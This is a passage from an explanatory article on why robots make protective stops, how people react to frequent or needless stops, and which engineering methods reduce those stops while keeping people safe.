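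Disabled people may also depend on the robot that gets stuck. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) describes trials of a robot that guides blind people. On one route, it repeatedly failed to detect a slanted wall until it was too close to move. It kept announcing an obstacle and a wall, but the users had to call for help and explain the problem before anyone moved the robot.

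The helpers in these trials were actors. Several participants said they would be uncomfortable asking strangers to move such a heavy machine, and weren't sure what they would do outside the study. A sighted person can walk away from a stuck robot, but a blind person in an unfamiliar place may be left without a guide, so one long halt could matter more to them than dozens of short ones.

### Vacuum cleaners, mowers and the first home humanoids

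Far more people live with a robot vacuum cleaner than with any other service robot, but there seem to be no good public figures on how often these robots get stuck and need their owner's help. Cables, socks and hair jam the brushes, and low furniture traps the body. These stops protect the machine more than its owner, because a robot vacuum cleaner is light and slow enough to bump into a person's foot without doing much harm.

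A robot vacuum's most important stop keeps it from falling down stairs. Sensors underneath shine infrared light at the floor and measure how much comes back. At the edge of a step, very little does, so the robot stops and turns away. A black rug can also absorb most of the light, so some robots treat it as a drop and refuse to cross it. If the owner covers the sensors, the robot will clean the rug, but it can then fall down the stairs, possibly onto someone below.

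How much a halt matters at home depends mainly on whether anyone is there. If a vacuum cleaner jams five minutes into a one-hour run while its owner is at work, the owner loses 55 minutes of cleaning to a problem that takes ten seconds to fix. In an office like those where the CoBots worked, somebody would probably have walked past. Counting only how often owners step in would therefore miss most of the lost cleaning time.

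Robot mowers need a stricter rule because they have blades. They normally stop the blades when someone lifts or tips them, but a steep bank or a hole can set off the same sensor when nobody is near. Someone then has to walk across the lawn to restart the mower, but a child can lose a finger or toe if it fails to stop when it should, so it makes sense for a mower to stop much more readily than a vacuum cleaner. A lift sensor also reacts too late to protect a foot that slides under the edge, so the housing has to keep feet away from the blades.

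Home humanoids are so new that there is little data on how often they stop. 1X began taking orders for its humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, and planned for a remote operator to control the robot during chores it couldn't yet do. This spares the owner from stepping in, but lets a stranger see into the home through the robot's cameras. To judge that trade-off, a household needs to know how often the operator takes over and for how long, and 1X doesn't seem to have published either figure.

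## How do people judge and treat a robot that stops often?

Feeling safe around a robot, finding it useful and understanding its behaviour are separate judgements, and a change that improves one can worsen another. For example, a nurse waiting behind a stopped robot may feel safe but think the robot is useless and not know why it stopped. These judgements affect safety as well as comfort, because people who lose patience with a cautious robot may ignore it, block it or disable its safeguards.

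### Stopping in the way and stopping at the side

In *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors*, Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem (2024) asked 12 people with design experience to walk six times through a small indoor crossing, where the main path was only 1.2 m wide. An operator steered a half-metre-long wheeled robot around them. The participants pressed a button whenever they found the robot's behaviour inappropriate, and afterwards explained each press while watching a video of it.

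Of the 139 logged instances, the robot blocked people's way in 59 and accelerated at the wrong moment in 48. Acceleration mostly made people worry about their safety, while blocking interfered with their walk, delayed them or forced them to think about how to get past. Of the 14 comments about the robot's speed, 12 were that it was too slow or standing still. A robot that stops in somebody's path can therefore be a nuisance even if it seems harmless.

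A week later, the same people rated 12 ways the robot could have responded to each instance, on a scale from −2 to +2. Moving to the side and then stopping had the highest average rating, 1.19, and carrying on regardless had the lowest, −1.43. This fits the pilot study in a residential corridor, where a robot that stopped in front of people generally got the lowest rating. Together, the two studies suggest that people mind where the robot stops more than the fact that it stops.

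The evidence is thin, though. The participants only imagined the 12 responses, and in an open hall they might not care whether the robot moves aside. The statistical tests also seem to treat the 139 instances as independent, although two people supplied 18 each and another supplied only two.

In all 139 interview answers, participants suggested that the robot change its behaviour, and none suggested that the person should. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a robot should adapt while people carry on as before. But the participants had just marked the robot's behaviour as wrong, so they had little reason to propose changing their own.

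### What people infer from a pause

The participants in Delft thought the robot had changed its behaviour after 96 of the 139 button presses, but the operator didn't know when anyone had pressed the button. People look for reasons for a robot's movements and often find ones that aren't there.

The same thing happened in an English house equipped for robot research, where 38 people helped a wheeled robot clear away cups. The experimenters had not planned it, but on about 8% of the robot's trips between stations, its navigation software had trouble calculating a path. The robot then paused while its head tilted up and down, and if the trouble lasted 25 seconds, it turned on the spot.

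Some participants thought the robot paused out of diligence, and one wrote that it had "checked surroundings very well before moving back". Others thought it was confused, and several felt uneasy. One man found the robot less predictable after a pause but also safer, because he wrongly took the pause as a sign that it was being more careful. These comments answered a general question about how the robot had handled the task, so they don't show what share of people would react in each way.

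A wrong guess about why a robot stopped can be dangerous if it makes people too trusting. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* combines five small studies of robots that move carts in Amazon's warehouses. In one, 16 workers walked near a robot and described their thoughts aloud. When it stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, one worker decided that it had good brakes and added, "I think it could stop for a person."

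A robot with good brakes can still hit a person its sensors miss. The warehouse robots sometimes mistook reflections on the floor for objects. If a reflection had stopped this one, the worker's confidence was based on a sensor error.

Workers in these studies wanted predictable movement above all, with few jerks and no sudden reversing. In another study, 20 workers and managers acted out encounters with robots. Most of the groups wanted the robot to stop at least briefly when it noticed somebody, so that the person would know it had seen them. Such a stop may not be needed for safety, but it can still be useful to the worker.

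Stopping is a useful sign that a robot has noticed someone only if the robot rarely stops for other reasons. Suppose a robot fails to detect 5 of every 100 people it meets, and reflections make it stop in 30% of encounters whether or not it has detected anyone. One or two of the five undetected people will see it stop and wrongly conclude that it has noticed them. They may then step in front of it.

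Stopping to greet people also takes a lot of a robot's time. A loaded MiR250 loses about seven seconds each time it stops from full speed, so greeting 60 people an hour this way would use nearly 12% of its working time. Some workers suggested that the robot beep or move its eyes instead, which would take almost no time.

Amazon had not yet tested these wishes on its robots, and they depended on what workers thought a robot could do. Most participants first proposed that the robots drive in a straight line and let people walk around them. They asked for right of way only after the researchers suggested that robots might become smarter.

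### Does an explanation make a stop more tolerable?

Some experiments suggest that stopping reduces people's trust in a robot. In one, people trusted a robot less after it froze in mid-sentence while playing a cooperative game with them. They lost less trust if the robot picked up where it had left off than if it started again from the beginning, and less still if it also gave a reason for freezing.

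When a robot freezes in conversation, the player loses a few seconds, but the robot blocks nobody's way. A porter pushing a patient on a trolley may understand why a robot has stopped and still be unable to get past it. The explanation would help more if it told the porter what to do, such as step back half a metre to clear the robot's detection field. The robot that guided blind people repeatedly announced the obstacle, but its users still had to call for help.

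Signals can also confuse people. In the Amazon study with turn-signal lights, some workers didn't realise that the lights worked like a car's. Workers near Proteus, a later Amazon robot, relied on whichever signals made sense to them, such as its lights, sounds or movements, and were uncomfortable not knowing what the others meant. Any extra signal whose meaning isn't obvious therefore requires training, which a company can give its employees but not visitors to a hospital.

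The robot's explanation for stopping also has to be true. If it announced "waiting for you to pass" at every stop, it would sometimes say so when it had stopped for a patch of sunlight, and people nearby would learn to trust that it had detected a person when it hadn't.

There seem to be few public tests of explanations for ordinary protective stops. A useful test would have the same robot stop in the same corridor with and without a message, and record how long people waited and how they felt.

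### How close do people let a robot come?

The distance at which people feel comfortable with a robot may be too short for it to stop in time. In *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*, Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025) let 48 people set a robot's speed and stopping distance. The robot was an arm on a ceiling rail in a laboratory kitchen. It carried nine objects towards them, from a sponge to a chef's knife, and also approached with an empty gripper. Participants adjusted two sliders and repeated each approach until they were comfortable.

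Other people had already rated how dangerous each object seemed in a robot's grip, on a scale from 0 to 100. If d is that rating, straight lines fitted the preferences fairly well:

speed in cm/s = 73.3 − 0.105·d

distance in cm = 15.2 + 0.144·d

For the sponge, rated 7.4, this gives a speed of 73 cm/s and a stop 16 cm from the chest. For the knife, rated 70.8, it gives 66 cm/s and 25 cm. The arm started 180 cm away, so the more cautious approach takes only about a tenth of a second longer. In a handover, the robot can respect people's feelings with almost no delay.

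Both distances are far shorter than separation monitoring would allow. With the earlier example values for reaction time, braking and margin, a robot moving at 66 cm/s needs a field of about 1.29 m, because the formula assumes that the person may walk towards the robot. The participants stood still, expected the robot and had set its speed themselves. Their comfort is good evidence about handovers in a quiet kitchen, but it doesn't justify a shorter field in a corridor.

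The speed preferences may also be too low, because the arm's top speed was 76 cm/s and many people chose settings close to it for the harmless objects. Three quarters of the participants were 33 or younger. Appearance mattered too, as people kept the empty gripper slightly farther away than the harmless objects, and several said it looked as if it was going to choke them.

People are sometimes more comfortable with a faster robot than a slower one. Oechsner and colleagues cite an experiment by Neggers in which a robot passed people at four speeds. At the closest distance, 60 cm, people preferred the slowest speed, 35 cm/s. At 80 cm and beyond, they preferred 80 cm/s, apparently because the slower robot kept them waiting.

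In Amazon's focus groups, workers wanted robots to stay 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.6 m) away, especially when moving fast. But the warehouse walkways that Fraune and Knepper describe are mostly 1.2 to 1.8 m wide. A robot that kept the workers' preferred distance could not pass anyone in a walkway that narrow, so it would have to stop or turn back each time it met someone. People who ask for more space may not realise that this would make robots stop more often.

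### Do needless alarms make people stop responding?

Repeated needless warnings make people trust a warning less and respond to it less often or more slowly, which psychologists call the false-alarm or cry-wolf effect. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, about nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine, so when half were genuine, they answered about half. This saves effort, but people also miss genuine alarms because they can't tell in advance which ones are false.

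The effect should be strong around robots, where dangers are rare and there can easily be a hundred needless stops for each needed one. But a protective stop, unlike a warning, doesn't depend on anyone responding to it, so it works even if people no longer trust the robot.

Frequent stops can weaken the safety measures that depend on people. Bystanders may ignore a robot's warning beep, and staff may restart a halted robot without looking for the cause. Suppose faults halt a robot 50 times a month, and one halt in 100 has a cause that matters, such as damage from a collision. A worker who checks carefully every time will find such a cause about once every two months, so restarting the robot without looking will soon seem reasonable.

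Cars offer some evidence of how people treat systems that intervene by themselves. About ten years ago, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked which safety systems owners had left on in cars brought in for service. Systems that warn of a crash ahead or brake to prevent it were on in more than 90% of cars, but lane-keeping systems were on in only about half. One plausible reason is that lane systems beep or tug at the wheel on ordinary drives, while emergency braking rarely intervenes. The comparison is imperfect because many braking systems switch back on whenever the car starts.

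The finding applies better to a robot's owner than to the people who walk past it. Like a driver, the owner sees every intervention and can change the settings. A hospital visitor may encounter the robot only once, and so has no history of false alarms to learn from.

The cup-clearing experiment offers slight evidence of how trust changes over repeated encounters. One woman grew more comfortable with each of the first three rounds. In the fourth, the robot paused, then turned in a circle, and she wrote that it seemed to have lost control. Still, she said at the end that the robot had come to feel more natural. All four rounds took place in one afternoon, so they can't show how people would react after four months. There seem to be no published trials that follow the same staff for that long while a robot stops needlessly around them.

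### Why workers disable machine guards

Factories provide much better evidence of what people do when a safeguard slows them down. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed safety specialists and others for the German accident insurers and examined about 200 machines in detail. According to the full report, which DGUV publishes in German, the 940 respondents estimated that just under 37% of safeguards were out of action permanently or some of the time. DGUV's English press release gives the figure as 37% of machines, which is different because one machine can have several safeguards.

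The insurers repeated the survey with 839 respondents between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* estimates that 27.2% of machines had a disabled safeguard, 10% permanently and 17.2% for certain tasks. Of the respondents, 57% believed that the practice had declined over ten years. The older survey's estimate of 37% was for metalworking, while the newer survey covered all industries. In wood and metal firms, the new estimate was 39.6% of machines, so the two surveys don't show an improvement there.

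Both surveys rely on estimates by people who know the factories, not on counts. The newer survey recruited respondents largely through safety fairs, seminars and journals, and people who care about the problem may have been more likely to answer.

Workers disable safeguards mainly to save time. In the 2006 survey, 43% of the reasons given concerned faster work, pressure to perform or higher output. Respondents to the newer survey said workers most often disable safeguards while clearing faults (63%), setting up a machine (52%) or repairing it (51%). In these tasks, a worker often has to watch the moving parts closely or move them in small steps, and the guard gets in the way.

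Workers sometimes have little choice but to disable a safeguard. In the cases from 2006 where they had done so for setup or automatic running, roughly 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. When workers had disabled a safeguard for a particular task, they also left it off for automatic running in more than two thirds of cases.

Machine operators also rated disabling safeguards as less dangerous than inspectors did, at an average of 2.5 against 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 6. The report attributes the gap to experience, since someone who has got away with it a thousand times concludes that nothing ever happens. The inspectors' ratings are opinions too, but 27 of the roughly 200 machines had already had an accident and 13 a near miss, though the disabled safeguard was not always the cause. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body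 that follows occupational risks, puts injuries from disabled safeguards in Germany at about 10,000 a year.

Half of the respondents in the newer survey had seen a case in which a superior knew a safeguard had been disabled. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere. They were also about twice as likely to report that it had caused an accident (37% against 18%). Tolerance may well encourage the practice, but managers may also have more reason to tolerate it when machines are awkward to use.

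A service robot's safeguards resemble only some of these. In the newer survey, 45% of respondents said that workers often or permanently disable movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when they open. Only 15% said the same about light barriers and similar devices, and DGUV attributes the difference to these devices hindering workers less. A robot's laser scanner is in the same group as light barriers. But it may hinder people more than most of those devices do, because a robot driving through a busy building moves its protective field to where people are walking.

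Hospital staff are unlikely to tamper with a scanner, and it is easier for them to switch the robot off or not use it. Its owner can also shorten the protective fields if the maker allows this. An unused robot injures nobody, but porters then have to do its work.

### Who gives way to whom?

Passers-by can stop a robot by standing in front of it. The game of chicken, a standard example in game theory, shows why they might. Two drivers race towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve first. In a corridor, a person who makes the robot give way saves a second or two.

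Suppose a person and a robot meet at a narrow door, and use these invented numbers. If both slow down, each loses one second. If only one gives way, that one loses two seconds and the other loses nothing. A collision is as bad for each as losing 100 seconds.

| | Robot gives way | Robot keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Person gives way** | Person loses 1, robot loses 1 | Person loses 2, robot loses 0 |
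| **Person keeps going** | Person loses 0, robot loses 2 | Person loses 100, robot loses 100 |

Let p be the chance that the robot keeps going. A person who walks on loses 100p seconds on average, and one who gives way loses 1 + p seconds, so walking on is better whenever p is below 1/99, or about 1%. If the robot fails to stop for only one person in a thousand, anyone who knows this and cares only about time will walk on, and the robot will lose two seconds at every such meeting. The more reliably the robot stops, the more time a person saves on average by walking on instead of giving way.

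The harm a collision could do matters just as much. If being hit by a car could kill a person, and that is as bad as losing a million seconds, walking on to save one second makes sense only when the chance of being hit is below about one in a million. A slow, light robot should therefore be easier to exploit than a driverless car. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball applied similar reasoning to cars in 2018 and suggested that pedestrians might take over streets where every car reliably yields.

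#### A robot that ignored everyone

In the doctoral thesis *Perceived Appropriateness*, Zhou (2025) observed the opposite case, a robot that deliberately ignored people. The 50 kg robot drove at 1 m/s along pavements and streets at a former navy base in Amsterdam. An operator a few metres away stopped it if somebody was within 50 cm of its front. In more than 30 hours, observers recorded 427 encounters in which somebody had to give way to prevent a collision.

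The operator had to stop the robot in only 13 encounters. Most people moved aside early, usually by changing direction. Somebody deliberately blocked the robot nine times. It had to stop in three of these, and in five the person gave way late. The observers thought that people backed off because the robot didn't react to them.

This is what the game predicts for a machine that looks as if it will not stop. But there was no second robot that always yielded, so we can't tell how much this appearance contributed. People may also step aside for any unfamiliar machine. The method also depends on people not knowing that the operator always stopped the robot at the last moment, which regular passers-by would learn within weeks.

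People who gave way to the robot didn't necessarily approve of how it behaved. In 32 interviews with 60 of these people, most said they liked meeting the robot, but in 11 of the interviews at least one person thought it should behave differently. People were more likely to want different behavior on narrow streets.

Some people who made the robot stop weren't playing a game. In five of the 14 encounters with people who were standing still, the operator stopped the robot. Some of these people may not have noticed it, and others may have thought that they shouldn't have to move because they were standing still.

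Courtesy also limits how well the game describes real encounters. In Amazon's warehouses, the worker who can move more easily makes room for the one with the heavier load. Zhou's operators followed the same rule without meaning to. The robot met people carrying large boxes three times, and each time the operator gave way, against the study's instructions. People who follow such customs won't take advantage of a robot every time it would save them a second, but they may expect an empty robot to wait for someone pushing a full trolley.

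#### Children in a shopping centre

IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes a study by Dražen Brščić and colleagues of a robot that yielded to people. The remote-controlled robot, Robovie 2, patrolled a shopping complex in Osaka. If somebody stood in its way, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it turned round and went the other way. Unsupervised groups of children blocked it on purpose, and some treated it worse.

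The children weren't trying to get past the robot, so they didn't block it to save time. Researchers later interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused a robot in a shopping centre. Most said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed what they were doing. A curious child is rewarded when the robot makes its request and retreats, so the child has a reason to block it even with nowhere to go.

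*Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* describes how abuse escalated among nine children who kicked or punched a robot. They first approached it, then progressed from mild abuse to physical abuse to severe abuse. The model covers only children who became violent, so it doesn't show that a child who blocks a robot will go on to hit it. But a robot that stands still in front of a group of children gives the encounter time to escalate.

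None of this proves that yielding caused the abuse. The children in Osaka didn't meet a version of the robot that ignored them, so there is no comparison. Even Zhou's unresponsive robot attracted teasing or other deliberate attention in about 9% of its encounters. But the children's motives suggest that a duller reaction from the robot would make the game less fun.

#### People who block driverless cars

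The best-known cases with cars also have little to do with saving time. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them. In 2024, a woman in the same city filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and asked for her phone number, and the car waited until they moved.

These are individual reports, and there seem to be no public figures on how often people deliberately stop driverless cars or step out in front of them to save time. A human driver could also have refused to drive at the two men, but might have reversed, sounded the horn or found a way round. The Waymo was right not to hit them, but its stop protected them rather than the passenger, who was the one who needed protection.

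## Which methods cut needless stops without more injuries?

Engineers can reduce needless stops by shrinking the protective field, detecting people more accurately, scheduling work so that robots and people rarely meet, or adjusting the robot's motion before it has to stop. They can also shorten the stops that remain. Several of these methods have saved time in tests, mostly with robot arms in laboratories, but nobody seems to have shown how they affect injuries. Scheduling carries the least risk because it leaves the safety system unchanged. Most of the other methods keep the robot moving when it would previously have stopped, so people's safety depends on new sensors or software working correctly.

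### Safety zones that change size during motion

A fixed zone around a robot arm has to be large enough for the worst case, in which the arm moves towards the person at full speed and takes its maximum time to stop. An arm that is moving slowly, or away from the person, needs much less room. *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration* (Scalera, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that recalculates the zone while the arm moves.

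The controller represents the parts of the arm, and the person's head, chest and arms, as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends). It then calculates the shortest time in which the motors could stop the arm without exceeding their torque limits. As in the separation formula, it assumes that the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s during that time, and it adds the distance the arm would travel towards them. The total, plus a margin for error, determines how far the zone extends beyond the arm. If the zone touches one of the person's capsules, the controller stops the arm as calculated. Otherwise the arm keeps working, and the controller repeats the calculation.

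*An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's later test of the method on 27 volunteers. The arm needed about 0.17 s to stop, during which a person walks 27 cm. A static zone had to allow for 0.40 s, or 64 cm of walking. The controller also used the arm's actual speed instead of its top speed, and the zone's radius shrank from 1.75 m to about 0.47 m.

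The volunteers walked along taped paths past the arm, whose task took 30 seconds without interruptions. The table compares the new method with static zones and an older dynamic method that picks the stopping time from a short list of preset values.

| | New method | Older dynamic method | Static zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task time, people walking back and forth | 35.5 s | 42.5 s | 90.4 s |
| Stops per task | 7.3 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
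| Share of time standing still | 16% | 22% | 65% |
| Task time, people walking round the arm | 45.8 s | 55.4 s | Not tested |
| Stops per task | 28.3 | 35.6 | Not tested |

The new method took about 17% less time than the older dynamic one and 61% less than static zones. The 2022 paper gives savings of 26.5% and 60.8%, but both figures come from a single trial. In its 100 simulations, the average saving over the older dynamic method was only 8%. The volunteer tests are better evidence, although the volunteers' paths were chosen to take them into the robot's workspace repeatedly. With nobody nearby, all three methods would take the same 30 seconds.

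Even with the new method, people walking round the arm stopped it 28 times in 46 seconds. An arm that keeps halting and restarting is hard to predict, and the warehouse workers in Amazon's studies wanted predictable movement above all. But the number of stops is a poor measure of lost time. In the simulations, static zones caused only three stops per run, compared with about six for the new method, yet the arm stood still for 61% of the time with static zones and 8% with the new method.

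A small zone also leaves little room for error. A depth camera located the volunteers 20 times a second, but the controller can't keep the arm away from someone hidden from the camera behind a shelf. The controller also relies on a model of the arm's mass and friction, so an unexpectedly heavy load could make the real stop longer than calculated. An oversized static zone happens to leave room for some of these errors. The volunteers were 22 to 40 years old, had no mobility problems and walked at a constant speed, so the tests provide little evidence of what would happen if a child darted towards the arm.

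### Better detection in a motor factory

A robot also stops needlessly when its sensors mistake a cable or a tool for a person. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in a factory of their employer, the Korean robot maker Neuromeka. Two unfenced robot arms inserted and soldered cables in electric motors while workers approached to load parts and take away finished motors. The arms produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes.

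An earlier safety monitor with hand-written rules caused many false alarms in the cluttered workspace. The researchers replaced it with a neural network that uses 3D data from a laser scanner. Software divides the space into 5 cm cubes and marks those that the robot and its tools should fill. The network estimates which cubes contain anything else, such as a worker. If other objects fill more than 0.1% of the inner zone, the arms stop. If they appear only in the outer zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, the arms slow to 70% of their normal speed.

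To measure the downtime, Kim and colleagues recorded the production of ten motors with workers present, then replayed the recording with different safety rules. The network's stops and slowdowns added 9% to the production time, compared with arms that never slowed or stopped. A conventional rule, which stopped the arms whenever the scanner detected anything within 0.2 m of the table, added 23%. A version of the new system whose stop zone moved with the arms added 11%. At the robot's normal rate of 159 seconds per motor, the network would add about 14 seconds and the conventional rule about 37.

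Better detection may not explain the whole difference, because the new system can slow the arms where the conventional rule requires a stop. A fairer comparison would give both the same slow-down zone. The replay also measured only downtime, not how often the network failed to detect a person. Kim and colleagues call their monitor a research prototype, and it has no safety certification.

The method used to remove the false alarms could cause missed stops. The network was first trained on simulated scenes in which moving boxes stood in for people. It then detected obstacles in empty parts of the real workspace, because the simulation had left out things like cables, hoses and the gripper's motors. Less than eight minutes of real recordings without people, labelled as free of obstacles, were then added to the training data. This teaches the network to ignore those parts, but it might also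 learn to ignore a hand among the cables.

The 0.1% threshold could also let small body parts go undetected. If the stop zone measured 2 m³, 0.1% of it would be 16 of the 5 cm cubes, roughly as many as a hand and wrist would fill, so the arms might not stop for a few fingertips.

Arms that slow down instead of stopping can also hit someone. Kim and colleagues calculate a collision energy of up to 0.295 joules at the reduced speed, which is below the 0.49 joule limit they use for a hand but 2.7 times the limit for a face. They consider a blow to the face unlikely because the arms work 0.9 to 1.2 m above the floor, below the head of a standing adult. In a hospital or shop, a child's or wheelchair user's face could be at that height. Slowing to 43% of normal speed would meet the face limit but would reduce production. The calculation also assumes contact with a blunt part, although one of the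 arms holds a soldering iron.

### Scheduling work so that people and robots seldom meet

A robot that does a different job while somebody is nearby may not need to stop at all. In *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts*, Sandrini, Faroni and Pedrocchi (2025) measure the delay for each pair of human and robot tasks by dividing the time the robot's task takes alongside the person's by the time it takes alone. If the robot tests a circuit board in 20 seconds alone but needs 30 while somebody fetches batteries beside it, the ratio is 1.5. The robot could save those 10 seconds by first doing a job elsewhere and testing the board once the person has left.

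The software estimates these ratios from earlier runs, then searches for the assignment and order of tasks that should take the least time. It applies each ratio only while the two tasks overlap.

In the main experiment, 15 people took apart a laptop and remote controls while a robot tested a circuit board and sorted batteries. The job took 154.6 seconds on average with the planner that accounted for delays and 181.2 seconds with one that ignored them, a saving of 15%. It took 173.5 seconds with a simpler planner, which only kept the person and robot from working on neighbouring tasks at the same time. In simulations, the saving over the planner that ignored delays reached 18%.

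People were also less than 0.4 m from the robot in 0.85% of the measurements, compared with 15.95% under the planner that ignored the delays. Scheduling therefore saved time while keeping people further from the robot, whereas a smaller safety zone saves time by letting them come closer. Participants noticed fewer interruptions but felt about equally safe under all the schedules.

The schedule works only if people follow it. Someone who takes a break early may be beside the robot at the wrong moment, and the robot will then slow down or stop, as it would without the schedule. This causes a delay but doesn't disable any protection. In the simulations, the software took three to four minutes to plan about 20 tasks, which is too slow to respond to someone running late. A simplified version took 18 to 42 seconds, and its schedules were almost as good. Hospital visitors can't be expected to follow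 a schedule, but a hospital could send its linen robot round after visiting hours.

In *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how much a robot's safety system will slow it over the next 14 or 19 seconds, based on the positions of the robot and the person and where each is heading. They trained it on 1,000 simulated runs and, in a separate test, on 90 minutes of real work. Because the network learns from observed slowdowns, the engineer doesn't need to know how the installer set up the safety zones.

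Faroni and colleagues' method predicts slowdowns but doesn't yet prevent them. They plan to use the forecasts to choose the robot's next task. In their real-world test, the worker pressed a button to tell the system where they were going next, which passers-by in a corridor wouldn't do.

### Safety filters that correct a command

A safety filter checks the planner's commands before they reach the motors. It changes each command as little as necessary to keep the robot safe, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the safety limit.

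Suppose a robot drives at speed v towards somebody who is standing still at distance d. It can brake at up to a, and it must stop at least C short of the person. It needs v²/(2a) to brake, so the distance it has to spare is

h = d − C − v²/(2a).

The filter limits how fast this spare distance may shrink. It may fall by at most γh per second, where γ is a number the designer chooses, so the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero. If the robot accelerates at u, the spare distance changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/a). The robot's own movement uses up v metres every second, and speeding up also lengthens its braking distance. Combining the two gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

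u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

The table shows the result for a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, with a = 2 m/s², C = 0.2 m and γ = 1 per second. The planner's command is to hold that speed.

| Distance to person | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.45 m | 3.0 m | +4 m/s² | Nothing |
| 1.45 m | 1.0 m | 0 | Nothing, but the robot may not speed up |
| 0.95 m | 0.5 m | −1 m/s² | Brakes at half strength |
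| 0.45 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | Brakes fully, so the robot stops 0.2 m away |

A robot that started far away would already have slowed before reaching the last row. With γ = 2, it could keep its full speed until it was 0.95 m from the person, but would then have to brake harder. A larger γ therefore means fewer interventions but leaves less time to correct an error.

A filter can also steer the robot instead of slowing it. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an operator moved a humanoid's hand towards an obstacle, and the filter changed the hand's path to avoid it. There were no collisions in the four runs, but the system used visual markers to locate the obstacle, and people don't carry such markers.

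Parma, Tonola and colleagues combined a filter with the braking calculation for separation monitoring in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Standard monitoring assumes that the person approaches at a constant speed. Their filter uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict how close the person and robot would come if the robot had to stop. They compared two versions of their method with standard monitoring in a 15,000-second simulation using recorded human movements.

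| | Standard monitoring | Filter, free to leave the path | Filter, must stay near the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Target points reached | 100% | 63% | 93% |

The filter that stayed near the path completed 19 times as many laps as standard monitoring. The gap is this large partly because the standard version averaged only 15% of its normal speed, so a site with fewer interruptions would gain much less. The lap counts also overstate the useful work done, because an arm that misses 37% of its target points may often fail to pick anything up. The less restricted filter also swung the arm into the operator's workspace to avoid the operator, which creates a new hazard.

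In a test with a real arm, people sometimes moved towards it too fast for the filter. The arm's motors couldn't reverse immediately, so it was still approaching them after the predicted distance had fallen below the minimum. Parma and colleagues still conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but that holds only while the person and the motors behave as the calculation assumes. The researchers suggest a larger margin, which would bring back some of the needless slowdowns.

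*Can I join you?* (2026) applies a filter to humanoids moving around one another and makes a more cautious claim. It describes the filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions. Between updates, the filter treats a human-controlled robot as stationary.

### Margins based on past errors

A robot that predicts where people will walk needs a safety margin to allow for prediction errors. Conformal prediction sets this margin from the robot's past errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

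Suppose a robot has predicted 99 times where a person would be one second later, and has recorded how far off each prediction was. The software takes the 95th smallest error, say 0.3 m, and draws a circle of that radius around its next prediction. If the new error arises under the same conditions as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the person has at least a 95% chance of being inside the circle. If the designer had previously allowed 0.5 m, the smaller circle leaves the robot more room to pass.

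The guarantee is an average over everybody the robot meets. If one person in ten is a child, the circle could contain every adult and only half of the children, and still be right 95% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far outside the circle a person may be. The planner has not allowed for anyone outside it, although the robot may still avoid hitting them by passing on the other side or by stopping when its protective field detects them.

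A margin measured in a quiet corridor may also be too small at visiting time. According to *CoCoNav*, errors in predicting pedestrians vary with the surrounding scene, which makes the method's assumptions hard to satisfy in crowds. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a safety filter that adjusts its margin as it runs. The filter fell slightly short of its 99% safety target because the network that estimates the margin makes errors. Measuring errors separately at different times of day would help, but the robot would still have no suitable data the first time it met an unfamiliar crowd.

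### Making stops shorter

Automatic restart is the simplest way to save time. If a robot stops 50 times in a shift and a worker needs one minute each time to reach it and press a button, it loses 50 minutes. If it restarts automatically after two seconds, it loses less than two minutes, plus the time people spend in its way. Robots from Scalera's team and Neuromeka both restart automatically. Scalera's controller plans a new path from where the arm stopped to its next target, so the arm doesn't have to return to the start.

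A robot that restarts automatically may hit someone who is within reach but hidden from its sensors, such as a person crouching behind a table. Automatic restart is therefore suitable only where the sensors cover the whole area the robot can reach. After a collision or a fault, someone should look before the robot moves again.

Backing away can also shorten a stop, because the robot makes room without waiting for the person to leave. Parma and colleagues' robot arm backed away when somebody approached quickly, and a delivery robot could reverse out of a doorway. But a robot that backs away needs to detect people behind it as reliably as those in front.

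Some problems need human help, and the robot can shorten the wait by identifying the cause. After the 108-motor run, Kim and colleagues added software that recognises common faults and stops for an operator. Removing a foreign object took 8 seconds and replacing a missing cable took 16 seconds, but a jammed solder feeder took more than five minutes. The robot could handle some faults without help, such as by discarding a cable that wouldn't go in and trying another.

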